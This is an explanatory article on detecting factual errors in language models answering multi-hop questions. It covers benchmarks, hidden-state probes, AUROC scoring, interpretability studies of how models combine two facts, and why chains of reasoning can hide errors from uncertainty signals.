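# Detecting factual errors in language models through internal signals on multi-hop questions

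## Multi-hop questions, internal signals and how error detection is scored

A multi-hop question takes two or more separate facts to answer. One example is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" It comes from *HOTPOTQA*, a set of about 113,000 questions with answers that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) assembled from Wikipedia with the help of crowd workers. The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament. Answering the question requires knowing that Buddy Hield was its most valuable player in 2015 and that he plays for the Sacramento Kings, which is the answer in the dataset.

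A *hop* is a fact that a person or model must find or recall to reach the answer. Hield is the *bridge entity*, the unnamed person, place or thing that links the first fact to the second. "Which team does Buddy Hield play for?" has the same answer but requires only one fact, because it names him. Some multi-hop questions have no bridge entity. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA test questions by hand, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity and then ask something about it. Another 27% compared two things named in the question, such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

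Language models get many such questions wrong, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. A model may pick the wrong tournament winner but correctly recall that player's team, so its answer is false even though its last step was sound. Researchers working on error detection search for signs of the mistake in the model's computation, without looking up the answer.

### From memory, from passages, or step by step

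In the *closed-book setting*, the model receives only the question and answers from what training has stored in its parameters. If it writes the team's name straight away, it has to link the tournament to Hield and Hield to the team internally, without writing "Hield". This is called *latent multi-hop reasoning*. When the answer is wrong, the text doesn't show which hop failed.

In the *with-passages setting*, the model also receives text that contains the needed facts, often among irrelevant text. HotpotQA's standard version of this setting supplies ten paragraphs, two that contain the facts and eight that a keyword search on the question returned. The model no longer needs to recall the facts from memory, but it can still miss the right paragraph or combine facts from two unrelated paragraphs.

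A model can also produce *written reasoning*, often called chain of thought, in which it writes its intermediate steps before the answer. The model then writes Hield's name, or some wrong name, in a statement that a person or a program can check.

Models can reason in writing with or without passages. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models reason step by step over excerpts from company filings. The same benchmark can also be used in more than one setting. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran HotpotQA both with and without its paragraphs, so a detector's score "on HotpotQA" means little unless the version is specified.

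### What a transformer computes for each token

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention block gathers information from the tokens so far and adds it to the vector. A feed-forward block then transforms the result and adds its own contribution. For the token at position t and layer l:

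h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + attention(l, t) + feedforward(l, t)

The vector h(l, t) is the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. A model with 32 layers that writes a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states for the answer alone, so anyone building a detector has to choose which ones to read. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the state at the question mark can reflect the whole question but none of the answer, while the state at "Kings" can reflect both.

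Attention blocks consist of several *heads* that work side by side. For the current token t, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every token j up to that point:

a(t, j) = softmax over j of [ query(t) · key(j) / √d ]

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share a(t, j) is an *attention weight*, which measures how much token t draws on token j in that head. At the end of the Hield question, one head might put most of its weight on "MVP" and another on "team". Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute very little.

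After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The *token probability* is the probability that the model gave to the token it actually wrote. Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This number depends on the answer's wording as well as the model's confidence in the fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". The probability is split among the three phrasings, so each gets only part of it even though the city is not in doubt.

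An *internal signal* is any quantity that a detector reads from the model's computation, whether from hidden states, attention weights or token probabilities. Some detectors, such as the one in *CrossHallu* (2026), use all three, extracting them for every generated token and joining them into one list of features for a classifier. *HaluNet* (2025) leaves out attention and combines hidden states with the likelihood of the generated token and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens. Wang, among others, calls token probabilities "output-level" signals and reserves "internal" for hidden states, which is why a paper can contrast internal signals with probabilities. Reading hidden states or attention weights requires access to the network itself, so researchers mostly work with models whose weights they can download.

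### The detection task

Orgad and colleagues define the task formally. A model receives a question q and generates an answer ŷ. Comparing ŷ with a reference answer gives a correctness label z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The detector can use q, ŷ and the internal signals, but not z, a search engine or a second model. It returns a risk score s, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

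The label can be wrong when the reference answer is out of date. HotpotQA's reference answers come from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017, when Hield played for Sacramento. By December 2026 he was playing for the Chicago Bulls, according to The Tribune's *'Buddy' validating Bulls' decision to trade for him* (2026). A closed-book model that answers "the Chicago Bulls" is then correct but gets z = 0, and the scoring penalises a detector that rightly gives this answer a low risk score. Farquhar and colleagues raise a related complaint that fixed reference answers cannot capture how precise an answer needs to be, since a full date and a bare year may both be acceptable.

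A *factual error* is an answer or intermediate statement that is false. Many papers use the term "hallucination" instead, but it has no agreed meaning. Orgad and colleagues apply it to every kind of error a model makes. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that it should refer only to errors the model states without any sign of doubt, a definition they found in 35% of the papers they audited. The narrower term "confabulation" has been given nearly opposite meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary and may change with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that persists through every rephrasing and sampling setting they try.

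### Confident and wrong

An obvious way to get a risk score is to measure uncertainty, treating an answer as riskier if the model spreads its probability over many answers or gives a different answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. High entropy predicts errors fairly well, but they say the method does not suit errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

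Uncertainty describes how a model's probability is distributed, not whether its answer is correct. Wang measured uncertainty and error separately on FinQA, a benchmark of numerical questions about company filings. Each model answered every question once. For all the wrong answers and a sample of the right ones, Wang then drew eight more answers to the same question and counted the original as confident if all eight agreed with it. The table gives each combination of correctness and confidence as a share of all answers.

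| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B made more confident errors than unsure ones. By contrast, nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers were unsure, so filtering by agreement would discard many of them.

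A model can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected single-fact questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They then framed the same questions slightly differently, such as by having a child ask for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

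*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to grading. Most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for benchmark scores end up with models that guess.

How a study treats hedged answers also affects how well a detector scores. Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals from their data as too easy to classify. If a study counts hedged answers as errors, a detector can score well largely by spotting the hedges. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods and found that the detectors among them flagged expressions of uncertainty more readily than confident errors.

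### Linear probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict from internal signals whether an answer is wrong. The commonest type is linear and reads a single hidden state h, or an average of several:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w · h + b is 0, p is 0.5; if it is 2, p is about 0.88; and if it is −2, p is about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b so that p matches the labels z as closely as possible over many hidden states. Wang's probe estimates the probability that the answer is correct, so its risk score is s = 1 − p.

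Training the probe requires labelled answers but doesn't change the language model. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation, a single dot product per answer. A probe that works shows only that correctness correlates with some direction in the hidden states, which the model may not use when it answers.

### AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0.

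Suppose a model answers five questions, and the detector gives the two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and AUROC is the share of them in which the wrong answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the right answer at 0.3 had scored 0.4 instead, the tie would lower the AUROC to 4.5/6, or 0.75.

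AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. For the same reason, it doesn't determine which threshold to use. Flagging every answer that scores above 0.5 would catch one of the two errors here and wrongly flag one correct answer. Wang gives a more practical measure. If reviewers check the 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers that the probe ranks as riskiest, they find 45% of all the errors, compared with 20% if they pick answers at random.

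A published AUROC is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline and a breakdown of the answers it covers. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached 0.625 by exploiting surface features of the text. A probe at 0.70 is therefore less impressive than its distance from 0.5 suggests. Among confident FinQA answers, the best single output-level signal scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while the hidden-state probe scored 0.68 to 0.77. An AUROC for all answers can hide a near-failure on confident errors, which are the ones a reader is least likely to catch.

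### The open questions

It is unclear how chaining facts in multi-hop questions affects a model's internal signals. If the model picks the wrong player, its hidden states, attention weights or probabilities may still show traces of the mistake when it names the team, or the second hop may look like any other correct recall. Not all published comparisons support the common assumption among researchers that multi-hop questions are harder for detectors than single-fact ones.

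Researchers also disagree about which signals detect the errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from output-side information. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple choice. Wang's probe, by contrast, beat a trained combination of output-level signals by 0.11 to 0.16 among confident FinQA answers. Both results may well hold, since the studies differ in tasks and baselines and Wang's figure covers only confident answers.

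A model can answer some multi-hop benchmark questions correctly without combining facts. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the HotpotQA test questions they sampled need only one of the two paragraphs. A model may also find a *shortcut*, a way to the right answer that does not combine the facts the question was meant to require, and the grader will still mark that answer correct.

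## How a model connects two facts internally, and where the connection fails

Completing the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" takes two hops. The first identifies the singer, Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge entity, and the second identifies his mother, Lula. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model has to make both hops in a single pass through its layers. A wrong answer may come from an error in either hop or from a failure to use the result of the first hop in the second.

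### One prompt, layer by layer

The simplest account has three stages. While the model processes the word "Superstition", early layers add information about the song to that word's hidden state, including who sang it. In the middle layers, attention heads copy this information to the hidden state at the last word, "is". Later layers then look up Wonder's mother, and the hidden state at "is" favours "Lula" as the next token.

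On this account, timing matters because particular layers store particular facts and a hidden state passes through each layer only once. Suppose layer 12 stores the name of Wonder's mother, but information about Wonder doesn't reach the state at "is" until layer 20. The model has both facts but can't combine them, because the state has already passed layer 12. Written reasoning avoids the problem because a model that writes "Stevie Wonder" feeds the name back in at the first layer.

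### Measuring each hop

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each of the two hops separately. (A different team created HotpotQA.) They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's output step to it as if it came from the last layer, a technique known as the *logit lens*. This gives a recall score for the bridge entity at each layer l:

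recall(l) = log of the entry for "Stevie" in softmax[ W · norm(h(l, t)) ]

Here t is the last token of the description, norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into token scores. The researchers then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the description no longer referred to Wonder. If the original wording gave the higher recall score, they counted the prompt as showing the first hop. This would happen half the time by chance.

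For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Wonder changes what the model does next. They compared its next-token probabilities for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ [ H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂) ]

H is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. A higher consistency score means the completions are more similar. The researchers shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises recall and checked whether consistency also rose. The test compares the model with its own one-hop answer rather than with the truth, so a model that is wrong about Wonder's mother can still pass.

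The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best-scoring layer.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, different relation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but not at using it. In the 7B model, both hops passed together for 0.46 of prompts when the song was swapped and 0.38 when the relation was swapped, compared with 0.25 by chance. For the song swap, the hops passed at separate rates of 0.71 and 0.64. If they were independent, both would pass for about 0.45 of prompts, so the joint result is little evidence that one step leads to the other.

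The averages also hide large differences between types of question. On prompts that name a national anthem and ask for the president of its country, the 70B model passed the first-hop test every time when the anthem was swapped, and it passed the second-hop test 82% of the time. Only 12 of the 52 question types met the team's threshold for strong evidence of both hops when the 70B model was tested with a swapped entity.

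The recall score covers only the first token of a name, and the logit lens can misread early layers because their vectors may not share the final layer's format. Yang and colleagues note that they follow one route through one layer at a time, so they may underestimate how often the model combines facts. A nudge that shifts the output shows that the model can respond to the bridge entity, but it doesn't show that the model's normal answer depends on that entity.

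### The bridge arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined the cases most relevant to error detection, in which a model answers each single-fact question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. They started with 82,020 two-hop queries and removed those a model could answer with the starting entity (such as a song) or the relation left out. For instance, if a model already completes "The mother of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula", the full prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", doesn't test whether the model combines facts.

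Researchers read the hidden states with *Patchscopes*, a method that makes the model describe its own vectors. They copy a hidden state from the original prompt into a placeholder in a second prompt, which consists of short descriptions of things such as Syria and Samsung. If the model then continues the text by writing about Stevie Wonder, the copied state carried information about him.

In the six models tested, the bridge entity could be read at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of the questions answered correctly and 41% to 78% of those answered wrongly. The gap was much wider for the final answer, which could be read at the last token in 71% to 86% of the correct cases and 33% to 65% of the wrong ones. A model could therefore find the bridge entity and still answer wrongly, and many of the errors arose after that step.

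To trace how information moves from the end of the first hop to the last token, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to that position, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. This test and two other readings of the last token showed information passing between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

Their explanation for the failures is that the model identifies the bridge entity in layers too late for the second lookup. They tested it by *back-patching*:

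1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state of one token at some layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace that token's state at an earlier layer, say layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish from there and check its answer.

The saved state passes through layers 8 to 20 a second time, so the model can use the facts stored in them. The table shows when, on average, the bridge entity first became readable and how many wrong answers back-patching could correct.

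| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, answer right | Bridge readable, answer wrong | Corrected at end of first hop | Corrected at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
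| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

In reporting success rates of 32% to 66%, Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one will work. The rates show that the model could often retrieve the missing fact, but the team acknowledges that the technique is not a usable repair method.

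There is weaker evidence that the bridge entity appears later when the answer is wrong. The delay is three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but negligible in LLaMA 2 7B, and in two of the six models the entity appears slightly earlier in the wrong cases.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Layer-Order Inversion* that models resolve hops in layer order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions with labelled intermediate facts. They used Patchscopes to record the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the starting entity ("Superstition" in the running example) and at the last token of the question.

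If the model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before the answer. In Llama3-8B, this was true on average for two-hop questions, where the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the average order reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average even with four hops (layer 5.4 and layer 9.5).

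Counting individual questions gives a stronger result than the averages do. Among the Llama3-8B questions where both entities were readable, the answer came strictly first, contrary to the expected order, in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. The two-hop averages appear to follow the expected order despite these exceptions.

Some of this may be noise. Patchscopes can produce common names more or less at random from early-layer hidden states, and a country named this way may happen to be the answer. Liu and colleagues filtered out generations that had little to do with the question. One strict filter nearly eliminated the four-hop reversal in Llama3-8B (5.8 against 5.9), while another left a larger gap (5.1 against 5.9).

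Their alternative is that early layers recall many possible entities at once, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The words of the question alone can make some answers more available, before the model has identified the bridge entity. To see whether this early recall affects the output, they ran each question normally, replaced one internal activation with its value from a run with a corrupted starting entity, and measured the loss in the correct answer's probability:

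effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, run with one activation replaced)

In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last tokens did more damage than replacing them at the starting entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama3-8B, a stronger model, the last tokens mattered much less than the starting entity. GPT-J therefore seems to rely more on early recall of the answer, while the Llama3-8B result fits better with a route that begins at the starting entity.

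In the same study, Llama3-8B answered all the underlying single-fact questions correctly for 1,029 two-hop questions, but got 420 of those two-hop questions wrong. For four-hop questions, it got 397 out of 672 wrong. Liu and colleagues found two weaknesses in these failures. Early layers recalled the later entities in the chain less often than in correct cases, especially at the last token. In deeper layers, attention left the answer only as readable as the bridge entities, or less so.

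Back-patching does not settle the dispute. Biran's team argues that it gives a bridge entity resolved in late layers access to the facts in earlier layers. Liu's team thinks it strengthens weak early recall, which would also make a correct answer more likely. Under both accounts, a model can store every fact it needs and still fail, and much of the failure occurs after the first hop.

### Why the second lookup fails

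The second hop is easier to study in small models trained from scratch, because researchers control which facts and combinations appear in training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts and on two-hop combinations of only some of them. The model learned to combine facts in new pairs if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could recall that fact when asked directly.

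The connection failed because of what the upper layers had learned. For a single-fact question, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output token. A simple linear map predicted the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. The same kind of map was much less accurate for two-hop questions, because the upper layers had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation, which single-fact training had never required. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run one set of layers twice, it could use those layers for both hops and succeeded on every type of test question.

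A related explanation is that the model has two unconnected versions of the bridge entity. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that a model trained on a → b and b → c learns b as an output in one task and as an input in the other, and nothing in this training forces the two to match. The vector that makes the model write "Stevie Wonder" may not work as input to the part that looks up his mother. They confirmed this in a small model, which couldn't find the third entity when they inserted the hidden state for "the singer of this song" where the singer's name should go.

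Their remedy, the *identity bridge*, adds training examples in which the model repeats the bridge entity, b → b. They proved that, for a simplified one-layer model and a large number of entities, the right answer outscores all others on every unseen two-hop question with these examples, but not without them. The examples also helped in experiments with larger transformers, but accuracy fell as each starting entity took part in more combinations.

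However, the repaired model may not take the two steps. In the one-layer model, training built a direct link from a to c, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. They found signs of the same link in full-size language models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on single facts. When these models answered a two-hop question correctly, they also tended to give the right answer a higher probability for a garbled prompt that omitted the first relation, such as a request for the city where a novel, not its author, "was born".

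It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary pretrained models. Pretraining involves much copying and restating, which may already connect the two versions of an entity. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught made-up facts to existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with one learned in pretraining. Experiments that use only artificial facts may therefore exaggerate the problem.

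The training objective also affects how well a model connects two facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to a second round of processing. Two of their three designs answered unseen combinations of facts almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell. The decline came from the second hop, while the models could still recall both facts.

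### Shortcuts and newer models

A model may also complete the "Superstition" prompt correctly because its training text mentioned the song and Lula together. A follow-up to the LLaMA-2 study tried to exclude such cases with prompts such as one about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, among the strongest models of 2024, combined the two facts without written steps in only 8.4% and 7.6% of cases. The success rate was over 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

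Those figures are now out of date. In January 2026, Greenblatt tested several generations of models on one set of questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*). Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

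Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked as wrong any response that included reasoning. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still affected the Gemini figures.

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got their best results when the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after the question as filler. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Filler gives the model more tokens to compute with, but it can't carry a bridge entity found in a late layer back to an earlier one, because information only moves up through the layers until the model generates a token. Gains this large therefore suggest that finding the bridge entity too late is not the only problem.

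Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. On a selection of problems that Sol did badly on, Astra did well on some and poorly on others.

Open models still often fail to combine facts they know individually. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off, using only questions for which the model knew each individual fact. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains mixed in, they answered every two-hop question correctly. Accuracy still fell on longer chains, and at six hops Kimi, the best of the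 three, answered 29% correctly.

Supplying facts in the prompt only helps a model that has learned to use them. The 2026 study *Physics of Language Models* tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on a simple two-hop question about birth years. None reliably beat guessing, even though the prompt stated all the facts. The largest transformers got about 50% right, against 33.3% for guessing, but most of that advantage vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Detkov and colleagues also found that their far more capable models struggled when the facts formed a random network. These models could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

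### Five ways to fail, and the traces they should leave

The experiments suggest five cases an error detector may encounter. In four, the model answers incorrectly, and in the fifth it answers correctly without the intended reasoning. Some of the traces below were observed directly, and others were inferred.

- The model lacks the first fact and doesn't know who sang "Superstition". Its hidden states at the song title should then contain little trace of Wonder. Liu and colleagues observed such weak early recall in questions where the model lacked at least one fact. Attributing it to the first fact in particular is an inference, since they did not separate the questions by which fact was missing.

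- The model has the first fact wrong. It might take the singer to be Michael Jackson and answer "Katherine", the name of Jackson's mother. By inference, its hidden states should show Jackson clearly and at the usual layers, followed by a normal second lookup, so nothing would look weak or late. The experiments above searched only for the correct bridge entity and would have recorded this case as a failure to find Wonder.

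- The model identifies the bridge entity too late. Wonder should be readable, but only in higher layers than usual, with a weak signal for "Lula" at the last token. Biran's team observed this delay on average in four of six models, clearly in three. That the delay causes the error is an inference from back-patching, and Liu's team explains the same result differently.

- The model finds the bridge entity in time but doesn't retrieve the second fact. Wonder should be readable at the usual layers while "Lula" never comes to dominate at the last token. Liu's team observed this weak final signal when the model knew every fact. Pan and colleagues describe a related error in which the bridge entity outweighs the answer. By inference, such a model may simply write "Stevie Wonder".

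- The model reaches the right answer by a shortcut, which some HotpotQA questions also allow. "Lula" should be strong even though Wonder is weak or absent, and it should stay likely when the prompt omits "the singer of". Lin's team observed the direct link in fine-tuned models. Using it to identify a shortcut in a single answer is an inference, and a risky one, because an answer can become readable before the bridge entity even when the model knows every fact in the chain.

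## Why a chain of facts can hide an error from uncertainty signals

Suppose a model is asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", misidentifies the singer as Michael Jackson, and answers "Katherine". Katherine is Jackson's mother, so only the first hop is wrong, and a detector that looks for uncertainty in the second hop will find none. The argument that multi-hop errors are harder to detect than single-fact errors is based on cases like this. Whether the argument holds depends on how the model reaches its answer and what kinds of errors it makes.

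### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model gets each hop right 90% of the time and the hops are independent. The chance of getting all k hops right is then:

accuracy(k) = 0.9^k

This gives 81% for two hops and about 66% for four. If the hops are not independent, the figure can range from 80% to 90% for two hops and from 60% to 90% for four. It is highest when the failures all fall on the same questions and lowest when no question has more than one failure.

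Real models do worse than the formula predicts because they can know every fact and still fail to combine them. *Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering directly got only about 60% of multi-hop questions right when they had answered all the component single-fact questions correctly. Models in *Omanic* also made errors more often on the fourth step than on earlier ones, even when they answered each step separately, so one accuracy figure doesn't fit every step.

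A detector's AUROC can depend on where in the chain mistakes occur, but not on how many answers are wrong. With 90% accuracy per hop, 19% of two-hop chains contain a mistake. The last hop fails in 10% of all two-hop chains, and only the first fails in the other 9%. Of four-hop chains, 34% contain a mistake, but the last hop still fails in only 10%. A signal that reflects only the last hop therefore has a mistake to detect in 53% of the faulty two-hop chains and 29% of the faulty four-hop chains.

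*HyperProve* (2026) gives an example from a system that searches for passages one hop at a time. The correct chain ran from California to Samuel Brannan, then Sacramento, then Rio Linda. At the second hop, the system chose Francis J. Banfield instead, which led it to New York City and then New Jersey. The evidence it found after the error matched Banfield well but no longer matched the question.

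### When the model writes down the bridge entity

The probability of an answer a to a two-hop question q is a sum over every bridge entity b that the model might choose:

P(a | q) = Σ over b of P(b | q) · P(a | b, q)

P(b | q) is the probability that the model chooses bridge entity b, and P(a | b, q) is the probability that it then gives answer a. Suppose the model gives Stevie Wonder, the right bridge entity, a probability of 0.6 and Michael Jackson 0.4. Whichever singer it chooses, it then names that singer's mother with probability 0.9.

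| Bridge entity | Answer | P(bridge) | P(answer, given bridge) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Wonder | Lula (right) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Michael Jackson | Katherine (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

After writing either name, the model gives the final answer with 0.9 confidence. A detector that uses only the answer's probability can't distinguish the two cases, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. The cases differ only at the first hop, where the model gave one name a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain preserves that difference.

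Entropy at the first hop is less useful here. It is 0.97 bits whichever name the model then writes, so it can be used to identify the question as risky but not to tell which of the two answers is wrong.

Sampling can expose the error if it starts before the model names Jackson. If the model answers the whole question ten times, about four of the chains should name Jackson. If it keeps the sentence about Jackson and repeats only the last step, about nine out of ten answers will be "Katherine", and the agreement will look like confidence.

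*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) describes a weighted average over all reasoning paths as the ideal measure of confidence in an answer. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can compute this average exactly.

The example assumes that the model is unsure about the singer. If the model gave Jackson a probability of 0.95, it would look confident on the first hop too, and sampling would mostly repeat the mistake. The example also assumes that the model is equally confident on the second hop whether the bridge entity is right or wrong, but uncertainty at one written hop may affect the next.

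*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning first, the entropy over its answer options fell by 49% to 72% on the three benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the AUROC of its token probabilities dropped from 0.86 to 0.77. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, so the two AUROC figures cover different sets of errors, and the errors that remained after reasoning may have been harder to detect anyway.

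In wider tests, written reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 combinations of model, dataset, prompt, grading method and detector. Detectors that compare several samples were less affected than those that ask the model about its confidence. The results show that written reasoning can make wrong answers harder to detect, but they don't isolate the effect of a wrong bridge entity because the tests graded only the final answers.

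In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, replaced one intermediate result with a wrong one, and carried the error through the later steps. None of the output-uncertainty signals they reported distinguished corrupted from clean chains with an AUROC above 0.70, and in the instruction-tuned models the highest entropy at any token scored exactly 0.500. A linear probe on hidden states scored above 0.98.

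That result suggests hidden states can retain evidence of a mistake that the output probabilities don't show. But a model can check arithmetic using the numbers it is given, whereas it can recognise a wrong singer only if it knows the right one. The probe also did little better than chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer, even though it detected the planted mistakes.

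### When the model answers in a single pass

If the model answers directly, it doesn't have to write down a singer first. In the same example, "Lula" gets a probability of 0.54, "Katherine" 0.36 and everything else 0.10. If the model outputs "Katherine", the detector receives a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.9. This lower probability reflects the model's doubt about the singer, so the error should be easier to detect than the same error after written reasoning.

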